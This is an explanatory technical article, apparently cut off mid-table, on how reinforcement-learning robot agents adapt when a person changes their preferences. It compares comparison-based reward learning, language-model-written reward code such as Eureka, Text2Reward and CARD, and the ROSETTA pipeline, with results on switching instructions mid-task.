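# Adapting a reinforcement-learning agent when preferences change mid-task: one update or many feedback rounds

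## What changes when a person changes their mind, and what counts as one update

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program or a robot, by giving its actions numerical scores. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that score higher. Roboticists use the method for jobs such as stacking, pushing and placing objects, where writing a scoring rule is often easier than collecting demonstrations. This training fits behaviour to one scoring rule, but people who work with a robot change what they want. They add a condition, reverse an order or drop the goal.

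In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack three cubes in the order purple, green, grey. A person then asked, "Can you please do grey-purple-green?" Only the person's goal had changed; the arm, the table and the cubes were the same.

The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions, and training pushes the agent to maximise it. For the original tower, it might give a low score for gripping the green cube, a higher one for setting it on the purple cube, and the highest for completing the stack. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, which a person can watch. A feedback round is one cycle in which a person sees the agent's behaviour and responds to it, and the agent changes.

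*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the usual formal definitions. The reward function R assigns a real number to each pair of state and action, the policy π assigns an action to each state, and running π produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. Many robot studies write the reward as a weighted sum, R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ). Φ lists features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as the distance to a laptop, and the reward weights θ set how much each feature counts.

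Suppose the arm already builds the purple-green-grey tower in every rollout, and the person then asks for "grey-purple-green". The arm's reward is as high as it can go, but it no longer measures what the person wants. Further training on the old reward function would only make the arm steadier at building the wrong tower. The new request is also incomplete, since it does not say which colour goes at the bottom. The system has to infer that from the last rollout and the earlier instruction. Researchers call this step grounding, which means resolving what an utterance refers to in the scene, the last rollout and earlier instructions.

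### Four kinds of new instruction

A correction asks for better performance of the same task. In the cube example, a person might complain that the tower leans. In one recorded case, an arm failed to push a ball to the centre of a target, and the person said "no, get it to the center". The centre was already the goal in the reward function, so the person was correcting the arm's performance without changing the goal.

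When a person adds a condition, their earlier requests still apply. For example, they might ask for the same tower to be built more slowly. An annotator working with Srivastava and colleagues watched a robot arm put an apple in a drawer, then asked whether it could pick up the other items too. The goal then included a soup can as well as the apple.

A replacement swaps the old goal for a new one, as in the change from purple-green-grey to grey-purple-green. Some replacements go much further. After three rounds of feedback about pushing a ball, one annotator told the arm to stop pushing it to the goal and to make it spin in place.

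A contradiction reverses one thing the person said earlier, often in words that a listener can't act on without having heard the earlier remark. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of "red on top" followed by "other one actually". Even a listener who heard both has to work out which parts of the first instruction still apply.

These kinds can overlap. Srivastava and colleagues use a coarser division into corrective preferences, which leave the task requirements alone, and "preferential" (more plainly, task-changing) ones, which add to or change them. They put the soup-can request in both groups. According to the *ROSETTA* project page, 80% of the collected preferences change the task requirements and 25% are corrective; the total exceeds 100% because some preferences are both. A household might produce a different mix, since these preferences came from annotators hired through the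 freelance site Upwork, under rules that discouraged some requests, such as several goals at once.

After a correction, the old test of success still applies, so a rising success rate on it is progress. The other three kinds of change leave that test measuring partly or entirely the wrong thing.

### One measure of success, or a new one each round

In the fixed-goal problem there is a single measure of success, F, which takes a policy and returns a score. A person gives feedback over T rounds, and all of it serves the same end:

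maximise F(π(T)), the score of the policy that comes out of the last round.

The designer may know F and write it down in advance, as in the standard reward-generation problem that Srivastava and colleagues start from. F may also be a reward function that only the user knows, as in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). There, the user makes remarks such as "move farther from the stove" whenever such a change would raise the reward, and the robot has to infer the function from these remarks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* has the same structure. At correction number k, the person compares the trajectory the robot just ran, τ(k), with an imagined best trajectory, τ*. The best trajectory has no index k, so the target stays fixed while the robot's trajectory changes from round to round.

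The changing-goal problem, which Srivastava and colleagues formulated for ROSETTA, gives the measure itself an index. It runs as follows:

1. At round 0, the agent trains on a task description l(0), which yields a policy π(0).
2. At each later round t, the person watches a rollout of the latest policy, π(t−1), and states a preference h(t).
3. From the history l(0), h(1), …, h(t) and the latest policy, the system produces a new reward function R(t).
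4. Training on R(t) yields π(t), and the person's satisfaction with the behaviour of π(t) is F(t).

The aim is to maximise F(t)(π(t)) at every t. In the cube example, F(0) is highest for purple-green-grey and F(1) is highest for grey-purple-green, so an unchanged policy that was perfect at round 0 fails at round 1.

A poor round does less harm when the goal is fixed, because the next remark concerns the same goal and can correct the mistake. When the goal changes, the next remark may be about something else, in which case the person never gets what they asked for. Under a fixed F, every remark is also further evidence about one hidden target, so an agent does well to pool them all. But if the person changes their mind and the agent pools "purple at the bottom" with "grey at the bottom", it will conclude that the person was unsure about the order, when they were sure both times.

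*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a more general case for the index. Running the same reward-learning technique on the same person at two different times could give different scores for the same events, because the person's cognitive state may have changed. In the paper's extreme example, the two runs are 80 years apart. In the robot trials, a single video can be enough to change what the person wants, since they form the next wish after watching what the arm just did.

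The distinction depends partly on how the designer defines the problem. A designer can make the instruction an input and measure how well the behaviour fits it, and that measure stays the same however often the instruction changes. Some systems work this way. They need a model that can already handle whatever instruction comes next, so the difficulty shifts from adapting when the instruction changes to training the model beforehand.

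### Three costs behind the word "fast"

A single-step update is meant to satisfy a new preference after one round of human feedback. That one round can lead to a very large number of gradient steps, the small numerical adjustments by which training alters a policy. Claims that a method adapts "quickly" or "immediately" can refer to how many statements the person has to make, how much computation follows, or how long the person waits. In practice, a method can be quick by one of these measures and slow by another.

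ROSETTA needs only one statement per change, but it uses a lot of computation. For each batch of generated rewards, Srivastava and colleagues trained up to three policies from scratch, each on a different version of the reward function, and let the person pick the best result from videos. The person therefore has to wait for reinforcement learning to finish and then make a choice that a count of statements leaves out. They can choose only among the trained policies, so a better one may exist.

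Feature editing, the method of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, makes nearly the opposite tradeoff. A remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" prompts a short series of language-model queries that revise the list of features. The robot then plans a new trajectory without retraining a policy. Each round takes little computation, but the person may have to correct the robot several times and also supply demonstrations from which it estimates the weights.

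Computation also differs from waiting time. Three training runs side by side use three times the computation of one run, but the person waits only as long as the slowest takes. A robot that changes course within a second of a new command may be that fast because it trained for a long time before the person arrived.

### What "mid-task" means

In most of this research, people's preferences change during an interaction but between rollouts. For example, a robot arm finishes a tower, the person comments, and the next attempt starts from a fresh scene. The system therefore doesn't have to deal with a half-built tower, and it can take hours to respond.

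A few systems handle a change that arrives while the robot is moving. They use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a text instruction into motor commands. The same policy receives new text, and nobody writes a new reward function. *DeRail* (2026) defines the situation by a switching step, t_s. The robot follows a source instruction from step 0 until t_s, when a target instruction replaces it. The episode succeeds if the robot completes the target task from wherever it is at t_s.

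In simulated tabletop tasks, the model π0.5 completed the target less often the later the instruction changed. Its completion rate was 90.0% when the switch came at step 10, 73.3% at step 15, 52.2% at step 20 and 34.4% at step 25. The researchers discarded all unexecuted actions at the switch, so leftover commands cannot explain the decline. They attribute it to the camera image outweighing the text. In the training demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the policy tends to continue the grasp whatever the new instruction says. Even after extra training on the instruction "remain still", the policy often failed to stop.

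The remedy in *DeRail* needs no retraining. At each step after the switch, the system also queries the policy with the instructions for nearby competing tasks, and steers the arm's motion away from the resulting outputs. This raised success from 34.4% to 44.4% for switches at step 25, and from 5.8% to 54.6% on a harder set of tasks with switches between steps 15 and 21.

*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A robot told to fetch something else while it holds a box should put the box down properly before it turns to the new task, and a dropped object counts as a failure. The policy therefore either carries on, reverses its recent actions if it is touching an object, or moves straight to the new task if it is not. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 50 demonstrations for each of eight simulated tasks and compared it with two existing models.

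| Success rate (%) | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |

A policy's skill at individual tasks evidently does little to predict its skill at switching between them. OpenVLA-OFT was the best of the three when uninterrupted, but it failed almost nine times in ten when the task changed while it was holding an object. The cube-stacking arm would most easily follow a request for grey-purple-green before its gripper touches the green cube, the first one it has to move. In both studies, the policy switches between tasks it has already learned, so the results do not show that a robot can take up an unfamiliar goal mid-movement.

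### When an update counts as reliable

Speed of any kind is worth little if the new behaviour is not what the person asked for. Success rate, the share of rollouts that meet the success condition written into the reward, cannot show this alone. Suppose a person asks for grey-purple-green, but the system ignores the request and returns the old reward function. The arm builds purple-green-grey every time, and its success rate is 100%. The *ROSETTA* project page accordingly treats success rate as a sign that the agent can learn the goal it was given, and relies on the person to judge whether it was the right goal. One measure of that judgement is the satisfaction rate, the share of preferences after which the person was more satisfied than with the previous behaviour.

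After a person changes their mind, the behaviour should still follow any earlier wishes that stand. The request before the annotator's "no, get it to the center" was for the arm to start further back. The new remark did not mention the starting point, and the arm was still supposed to respect that earlier request. Similarly, if the person had asked the cube-stacking arm to move slowly before changing the order of the colours, the arm should keep moving slowly while following the new order. The wording "grey-purple-green" does not indicate which earlier wishes it replaces, so the system has to judge.

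Errors can build up over successive changes even when each change usually works on its own. In real-robot trials, Li and colleagues gave their policy chains of tasks, with each switch in the middle of an action. Success fell from 95.6% for one switch to 54.2% for a chain of five, which is about what a policy would reach if it handled each switch correctly nearly nine times in ten. The evidence on rewards rewritten between rollouts covers shorter sequences. Those that Srivastava and colleagues collected contain two to four preferences each, far fewer than a person would voice in a week with a household robot.

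## Refining one fixed goal over repeated feedback rounds

Most methods for teaching an agent through feedback assume that the goal stays fixed. Two families of these methods came before the work on changing goals. In the older family, a person compares pairs of video clips, and a neural network learns a reward function from these comparisons. In the newer one, which dates from 2023, a language model writes the reward function as code and revises it after each training run. The best-known examples of both are several years old, but later systems reuse their parts.

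### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor define in a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a robot to do one by showing a person pairs of one- to two-second clips and asking which was better. The person could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell, and the system discarded pairs they couldn't judge. Such agents may need thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to score every action, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the person's choices and used it as the reward function.

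An answer shows which clip the person prefers but not by how much, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the network gives to the steps in clip A, and R(B) is the same sum for clip B. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B), so only the difference between the sums affects the result. Equal sums give a probability of 50%. The probability is 73% if clip A's sum is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how likely one is to beat the other.

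The system fits the network by making the person's answers as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the sum of −log P(the clip the person chose) over the stored comparisons. In this basic form, every comparison carries the same weight, whether the person made it a minute ago or at the start.

The whole method is a loop with three parts, which run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning trains its policy to raise the total reward that the network predicts.
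2. The system cuts clips from the agent's behaviour, chooses pairs and shows them to the person.
3. The system stores the answers and refits the network, which changes the reward that the agent trains on.

Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the person's answers, then asked the person about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. This was meant to focus the person's time on comparisons that were still uncertain, but random pairs worked better on some tasks.

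In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) changed the loop so that the agent learns more from each answer. Before the first question, the agent explores without human input, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The first clips therefore show varied behaviour instead of the random twitching of an untrained agent. The system also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward function changes, so the agent can keep learning from old attempts.

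The two papers used these numbers of comparisons:

| Study | Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot benchmarks | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues | Walking and running | 400–1,400 | A program |
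| Lee and colleagues | Robot manipulation | 2,500–50,000 | A program |
| Lee and colleagues | Backflip | 50 | The researchers |

Teaching a similar robot to do a backflip went from taking 900 comparisons to 50 in four years. The hardest manipulation tasks still had budgets of up to 50,000 answers, or about 390 sessions of 128 questions, even though the program that answered knew the true reward and never made a mistake. The walking tasks needed far fewer. The two-legged walker had a budget of 1,400 questions, or ten sessions of 140.

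Comparisons are still in use. *Robometer* (2026) applies them to whole trajectories in order to train general-purpose reward models for robots.

### Having a language model write and revise the reward

A neural-network reward function is hard to read, and a person has to start answering questions again for each new task. A language model can instead draft a reward function from a sentence. The draft is ordinary code, so a person or another program can inspect its parts.

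Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short task description and the source code that defines what a simulated robot can observe. Their system also had access to a fitness function F, the fixed measure of success for the task. For opening a cabinet, F returns 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. F shows whether the robot succeeded, but it gives little guidance on the way there, so GPT-4 has to write a more informative reward. The search runs as follows:

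1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions independently of one another. Some contain errors, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. The system trains a policy on each working candidate and measures the policy with F.
3. The system picks the candidate with the highest score and compiles a text summary of how its training went.
4. GPT-4 receives that candidate and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

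Each search lasts five iterations, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, so each task had up to 400 candidates. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

The summary covers each term of the reward function as well as the final score. A reward function for turning an object in a robot hand might add a term for the object's orientation to a term for the fingertips' distance from it. The system records the value of every term at regular points in training, along with success rates and episode lengths, and reports the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The prompt also advises GPT-4 on how to use the figures. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the agent is not managing to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. When Ma and colleagues fed back only the score from F, the average result fell by 28.6% on one of their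 two groups of tasks. Two iterations of 16 candidates, with revision between them, also beat 32 candidates written at once.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 environments, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to count ties as wins, since Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. The researchers also used F both to choose between candidates and to grade the final result, which is reasonable when F is exactly what the person wants. A successor, *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), develops the policy alongside the reward and reports better results than Eureka on all six of its robot tasks.

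Many tasks have no ready-made F. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's feedback instead. After each round of training, the user watches a video of the robot and comments in ordinary language. The comment goes into the next prompt, GPT-4 writes a new version of the code, and the agent trains again.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a task in which the arm has to put one cube on top of another and let go. The success rate was zero with the first version of the code and almost 100% with the third, after two comments. This result comes from three samples of generated code. The researchers gave the comments themselves, though they looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code.

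The rise to almost 100% also depended on the first prompt, which contained an example of expert-written reward code for another task. Without the example, the comments helped less. On similar cube tasks, Xie and colleagues found that an example led GPT-4 to write a clearer staged reward, which gives credit for each intermediate step as well as the end result. The code had separate conditions for approaching, grasping and lifting, whereas without the example GPT-4 tended to add all the terms together. A person who sees only a video can report that the arm drops the cube but can't easily tell GPT-4 to reorganise its code.

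Every comment in Text2Reward leads to another training run. On the benchmark that includes cube stacking, one run took between half an hour and ten hours, so three versions of a reward could take from 90 minutes to 30 hours. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents CARD, a system that uses recordings of earlier attempts to reject bad reward code before training on it.

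CARD trains a policy on the first draft as usual and stores some of the resulting trajectories, each marked as a success or a failure. When GPT-4 produces a revised reward function, CARD applies it to the stored trajectories. A sensible function should score the successes above the failures. In its strict form, the test is:

lowest score of any success > highest score of any failure

The score is the average reward per step. Episodes often end as soon as the robot succeeds, so if rewards were summed, a long failure could score higher than a short success. In practice, Sun and colleagues relaxed the test and accepted a reward function if the share of successes it ranked correctly exceeded a threshold.

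If the new function passes, CARD trains a policy on it and adds the new trajectories to the store. If it fails, CARD skips training and gives GPT-4 the share of successes that outscored failures, plus details of two trajectories, so that it can try again. Applying a reward function to a few recordings takes very little computation, so a bad draft wastes far less computation than it would in Eureka or Text2Reward. CARD also queried GPT-4 once per iteration and needed two iterations, while Eureka used 16 queries per iteration and five iterations. On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, CARD's policies did about as well as policies trained on expert-written rewards, or better.

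The test can rule out a bad reward function, but a function that passes may still be hard to learn from. For example, a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for everything else ranks all successes above all failures, but it gives an untrained agent no guidance on what to do first. CARD still has to train a policy to find out whether a function is good to learn from.

### Why repetition helps when the goal is fixed

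Reward functions have flaws that people notice only when they see the behaviour. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while using only one of its legs. With 200 human comparisons, they trained it to walk on both. Xie and colleagues told a four-legged robot to lie down and saw from the result that the instruction didn't specify which way up it should lie. The user could then ask for the torso to be "top down, not bottom up".

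Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with a humanoid robot, where F measured only forward speed. They used a variant of Eureka in which a person's written comments replaced the automatic summary and GPT-4 wrote one candidate per round. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting robot and the original Eureka robot. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments because its gait was steadier and looked safer. It ran a little more slowly, so a search guided by F alone would have rejected it.

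The person also has to keep watching as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations they did not cover, and the learned reward was wrong there. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A person who is asked for comparisons throughout training can notice such behaviour.

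Repetition also helps average out careless mistakes. If a person presses the wrong key 10% of the time, the majority of five answers to the same question is wrong less than 1% of the time, provided the mistakes are independent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes in their model by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. On their robot tasks, real people's answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as a program's perfect answers.

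Averaging removes only mistakes that vary between answers. If a person consistently misjudges a certain kind of clip, more answers will make the network more confident in the error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for comparison-based methods, notes that inference can be poor when the model leaves out a teacher's systematic biases.

### How a change of goal breaks the loop

An agent that averages its feedback treats a change of mind like a run of careless mistakes, so the old preference can last long after the person has dropped it. In an invented example, a person compares fast and slow clips of a robot arm carrying a cup. The clips are otherwise the same, and the person chooses the fast one 40 times out of 40. Then they fill the cup with coffee and want the arm to move slowly, so they choose the slow clip every time from then on.

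If there are n new answers and every answer counts equally, the fitted probability P that the person prefers the fast clip maximises the log-likelihood of all the answers, 40 log P + n log(1 − P). This gives P = 40 / (40 + n). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fast clip's lead in reward is then d = ln(40 / n).

| New answers for slow | Fitted probability of preferring fast | Lead of fast over slow, d |
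|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 39 | 51% | 0.03 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 41 | 49% | −0.02 |

The fitted preference reverses only at the 41st new answer. Until the 40th, the reward function still gives fast motion a higher reward. If the reward depends only on speed, a policy that maximises it will move as fast as it can whether fast motion leads by 1.39 or 0.03. After the 41st answer, slow motion leads by so little that almost any other term in a fuller reward function would outweigh the difference. The person would have to choose "slow" 360 times before the network predicted that choice with 90% probability.

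In a real system, the person might not get the chance to give those answers. Christiano and colleagues' method favours pairs of clips for which its networks' predictions differ, and after 40 identical answers the networks would probably all predict that the person prefers fast movement. The agent would also have learned to move fast, so few clips would show it moving slowly. The person can only choose between the clips shown and cannot tell the agent that the cup now has coffee in it.

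The rescoring in PEBBLE does not solve this problem, because it updates the rewards attached to the agent's past experience but leaves the person's old answers in the store, where they keep shaping the reward function. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would have enough influence as the agent's behaviour changed. That limit would still keep all 40 old answers in the example. A designer could also give old answers less weight, which would make the reversal happen sooner.

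Starting from a language model's reward does not guarantee a faster reversal either. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines the two families by having a language model write a reward function once, then using human preferences to train a correction to it. In one locomotion task, the written function rewarded the robot for staying where it was, and the correction had to cancel part of that reward before the robot could learn anything useful. A reward left over from an abandoned goal would cause the same difficulty.

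Methods that revise reward code have no stored votes to overcome, but they keep the old goal elsewhere. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Across the revisions, GPT-4 changed a constant in the orientation term, gave the distance term a different mathematical form and added a penalty for spinning too fast. All three edits help the hand reach the same target, which stays fixed because the task description and F don't change during the search.

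If the person wants grey-purple-green after the cube-stacking arm has learned to build purple-green-grey, Eureka's training summary would still report a success rate near 100%. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to "rewrite the entire reward function" only if success rates are always near zero, which here favours small changes to code that still rewards the old tower. Even if GPT-4 happened to write a perfect reward for the new tower, the search would discard it, because a policy trained on that reward would build grey-purple-green every time and score zero under the old F.

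CARD's selection step would cause a similar problem. For the annotator who first wanted the ball pushed to a goal and then wanted it to spin in place, CARD's stored successes would be trajectories in which the ball reached the goal, and its stored failures would include some in which the ball barely moved. A correct reward for spinning in place would tend to score those failures above the successes. CARD would then skip training and report to GPT-4 that the new reward function was faulty, even though the old labels caused the mismatch.

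Text2Reward is more open to a change of goal, because it has no F and the user can type anything. But its loop still presents each comment as feedback on the existing code for the original instruction. In the published tests, the comments fixed a failing stack or clarified what "lie down" meant, so the original instruction remained valid. If a user asked for a different tower, GPT-4 might add a term for the new order but keep the old success bonus, so the agent would earn reward for both towers. Srivastava and colleagues later tested Eureka and Text2Reward against ROSETTA with one round of feedback per change.

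The person can start again with a new task description, a new F and an empty store of answers. All these methods would then work as designed, since the goal is fixed again. But starting again also erases earlier wishes that still apply, and the person has to rerun the whole loop each time they change their mind. For Eureka, each search can take most of a day of computation.

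## Writing a new reward from a single instruction

With ROSETTA, a person who changes their mind doesn't have to write a new task description or begin a new search. They watch a short video, say what they want in their own words, and get back a few videos of newly trained behaviour to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues presented the system at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and report that annotators were more satisfied after 86% of their requests. Between the remark and the new videos, the work passes through six parts:

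| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Video frames, object positions, current goal, the remark | Summary of the rollout, clarified remark, updated goal | gpt-4o |
| Staging | The grounding texts, environment code with the old reward | A plan in plain language, one outcome per stage | gpt-4o |
| Coding | The plan, the grounding texts, environment code, a checklist | Reward code and a success condition | o1-mini |
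| Checks | The draft code, one set of questions at a time | Revised versions of the code | o1-mini |
| Training | Up to three versions of the code | One policy for each version | Reinforcement learning |
| Selection | A video of each policy | The policy and reward for the next round | The annotator |

Both language models are OpenAI products from 2024. One passage in the appendix describes planning, coding and checking as a single conversation with GPT-4o. That passage may be left over from an earlier version, since Srivastava and colleagues name o1-mini as the coding model in the main text and on their project page.

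The pipeline has two versions, both for a simulated arm. In the continuous-control version, the policy sends the arm a small movement command at every time step, and the tasks are short, such as pushing a ball to a target. In the skill version, which is used for the cube tower, the policy chooses among three ready-made skills (pick, place and push) and decides where to apply each one.

### Grounding: what the person meant

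Grounding begins by turning the last rollout into text. In continuous-control tasks, gpt-4o receives every fifth frame of the video, the objects' coordinates and the gripper's state, and captions each frame. It then describes what the robot did between consecutive captions. Captions can be wrong, so the prompt gives the coordinates priority over them.

Next, gpt-4o receives this description, the person's remark, and a one-sentence statement of the current goal. It summarises the rollout and restates the remark as a clear command. In a separate query, it rewrites the goal sentence if the person has changed the task, extends it if they have added something, and leaves it unchanged if they only criticised the performance.

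The remark "no, get it to the center" shows why the model needs all this. On its own, "it" could mean the ball or the gripper. The arm had been pushing a ball towards a target, so Srivastava and colleagues map "it" to the ball (`self.obj` in the environment code) and "center" to the middle of the target (`self.target`). "Get" becomes "push" because the arm was supposed to move the ball by pushing it.

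"No" is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the goal was wrong or that the arm had performed badly. Here it meant that the arm had performed badly, since the centre was already the goal and the ball had missed it. If the coding model treated "no" as a change of goal, it could remove the correct part of the reward. The same words would have meant a new goal if the old goal had been the edge of the target and the arm had reached it.

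The new reward also has to include the earlier request, "can it start further back?", because the two requests don't conflict. In the grounded version of the remark, the ball missed the centre, and the arm should push it there "while still starting further back".

Even then, the arm may not be able to comply fully. Its starting pose comes from setup code that the language models are not allowed to edit, so no reward function can change it. At most, the function could reward the arm for drawing back before it pushes.

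Earlier preferences can also get lost. Srivastava and colleagues describe the history of preferences as an input to grounding, but their published prompt has a slot for the goal sentence and none for past preferences. An earlier preference therefore reaches the grounding model only if a previous update wrote it into the goal sentence. It can also reach the staging and coding steps through the old reward code.

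The goal sentence went wrong in the sequence that ended with a ball spinning in place. The annotator first asked for the arm to push the ball as far right as it could, and the goal sentence changed accordingly. They then asked for a spinning motion, and the new sentence, "Push a ball to goal position using a spinning motion", brought back the original target, which they hadn't asked for. When they suggested that the arm "just rotate the ball", gpt-4o kept the goal position again, and the annotator rated the result as neither better nor worse than the last one. They had to make a fourth remark, saying that the arm should ignore the target.

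People also use words that match nothing in the scene. One annotator wanted the green cube next to the "pink" cube, and gpt-4o took this to mean the purple one. The prompt includes a rule that the person never mentions anything outside the video, so the model must always find a match and cannot ask a question. Another rule separates praise from requests. In one of the prompt's examples, a person likes how the robot put a banana on a shelf but now wants it on a different shelf. The model should not treat the compliment as a reason to leave the banana on the first shelf.

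### Staging: breaking the goal into steps

A clear command specifies the end result, but the agent also needs reward on the way there. In the staging step, gpt-4o writes a plan that splits the task into stages, each with a single outcome. The outcome must be a change in the scene or the robot's state, such as the ball being in the corner of the bin, not an action. For the instruction "nestle the ball into the bin", the plan included a stage that rewarded placing the ball in the corner with a tight tolerance, which preserves some of the meaning of "nestle".

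The skill version allows only three kinds of stage, one for each skill. A plan for grey-purple-green could have four stages: pick up the purple cube, place it on the grey one, pick up the green cube, and place it on the purple one. Srivastava and colleagues ask for as few stages as possible because long plans are harder to train on.

The agent depends heavily on these intermediate rewards because its training steeply discounts future reward. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. Under continuous control, γ is 0.8, so a reward 10 steps away counts for 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of its value, and a reward 20 steps away for about 1%. Episodes last 50 or 200 steps. In the skill version, γ is 0.2. The finished tower comes three skills after the first pick, so at the first pick its reward counts for 0.2³, or 0.8% of its value. If the arm earned reward only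 for the finished tower, it would get a very weak signal to pick up the first cube.

The staging prompt also requires gpt-4o to follow the grounded remark as written, without guessing at further wishes. If part of a request is physically impossible or would require changes to the setup code, the model must write "I cannot do" and name that part, then plan for the rest. Under continuous control, its plan may never have the robot let go of an object. Gripping is usually the right action in these tasks, so agents have trouble learning when to let go.

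### Coding: a staged reward with numbers

From the plan, o1-mini writes two functions. One returns yes-or-no facts about the scene, including whether the episode counts as a success, and the other calculates the reward. The following simplified code for "get it to the center" is an illustration in the style that the prompts call for, not ROSETTA's actual output:

```python
# Stage 1: bring the gripper to a point just behind the ball
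gap = distance(gripper, push_point)
reward = 1 - tanh(5 * gap)

# Stage 2: push the ball to the centre of the target
d = distance(ball, target_centre)
if gap < 0.02:
    reward += 1 - tanh(5 * d)

# Bonus for success
if d < 0.02:
    reward += 0.5
```

The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so 1 − tanh(5d) is close to 0 when the ball is far away and reaches 1 when the distance is zero. It is just under 0.10 at a distance of 0.30 m and 0.76 at 0.05 m. The agent therefore earns a little more for every centimetre of progress:

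| Situation | Gripper to push point | Ball to centre | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper far from the ball | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.09 |
| Gripper close to the ball | 0.05 m | 0.30 m | 0.76 |
| Gripper in position | 0.01 m | 0.30 m | 1.04 |
| Ball most of the way there | 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 1.71 |
| Ball at the centre | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 2.40 |

The condition `if gap < 0.02` is a mask that turns on a stage's reward only when the robot has met the requirement for that stage. Without it, the arm could earn stage 2 reward for knocking the ball towards the centre from anywhere. The mask must test the previous stage, not the current one. If stage 2 gave a reward only once the ball was at the centre, the third and fourth rows of the table would both give 0.95, and the agent would have no incentive to start pushing.

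The checklist suggests a bonus of about a quarter of the reward available so far. Here the bonus is 0.5, because each stage gives a reward of at most 1. Another item on the checklist is to give the stages similar maximum rewards, so that the agent doesn't neglect a later stage because it adds too little.

The prompt itself contains an error of this kind. Its masking example is meant to reward a robot for moving a bottle to a box, but the formula is tanh(distance) instead of 1 − tanh(distance). As written, it would reward the robot more the further the bottle was from the box. The correct formula appears elsewhere in the prompt, so o1-mini has conflicting examples to copy.

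In the skill version, o1-mini writes less of the reward and only fills gaps in a fixed template. For each stage, it supplies a target position, a formula for how close the policy's chosen position is to that target, and a success condition. Choosing the right skill at the right place earns up to 5 points, and completing the stage earns 10. To place the purple cube on the grey one, the code must aim 4 cm above the grey cube's centre, because the simulated cubes are 4 cm high.

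Some requests change how the robot should move without changing its goal. After one rollout, an annotator said, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." Srivastava and colleagues show the code that ROSETTA generated in response, which with fuller variable names is:

```python
speed = norm(state[:, 7:10])
over = speed > 0.02
reward -= 0.5 * over
```

Positions 7 to 9 of an object's state hold its velocity in three directions, and `norm` combines them into a speed. The code deducts 0.5 at every step in which the speed exceeds 0.02 m/s, no matter how far above the limit it is.

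The prompts specify a flat penalty like this one because a penalty that grew with speed would be smallest for a robot that didn't move. But a flat penalty gives the agent no credit for slowing from 0.30 to 0.10 m/s, so it has to discover speeds below the limit by chance.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the code were added to the example above. At each step, the reward would be 2.40 with the ball at the centre and 1.04 with it still 0.30 m away. A fast push would lose 0.5 for each step the ball is over the speed limit, but could gain up to 1.36 for each step by which the ball arrives sooner. The agent might therefore get more reward by ignoring the request, and it would still count as successful unless o1-mini had written the speed limit into the success condition.

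### Checks before training

The coding prompt already contains advice on geometry and reward design, but language models can lose track of details in a long prompt. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeat the advice afterwards in smaller pieces, and o1-mini revises its code after each one. Under continuous control, the checks are:

| Check | Errors it targets |
|---|---|
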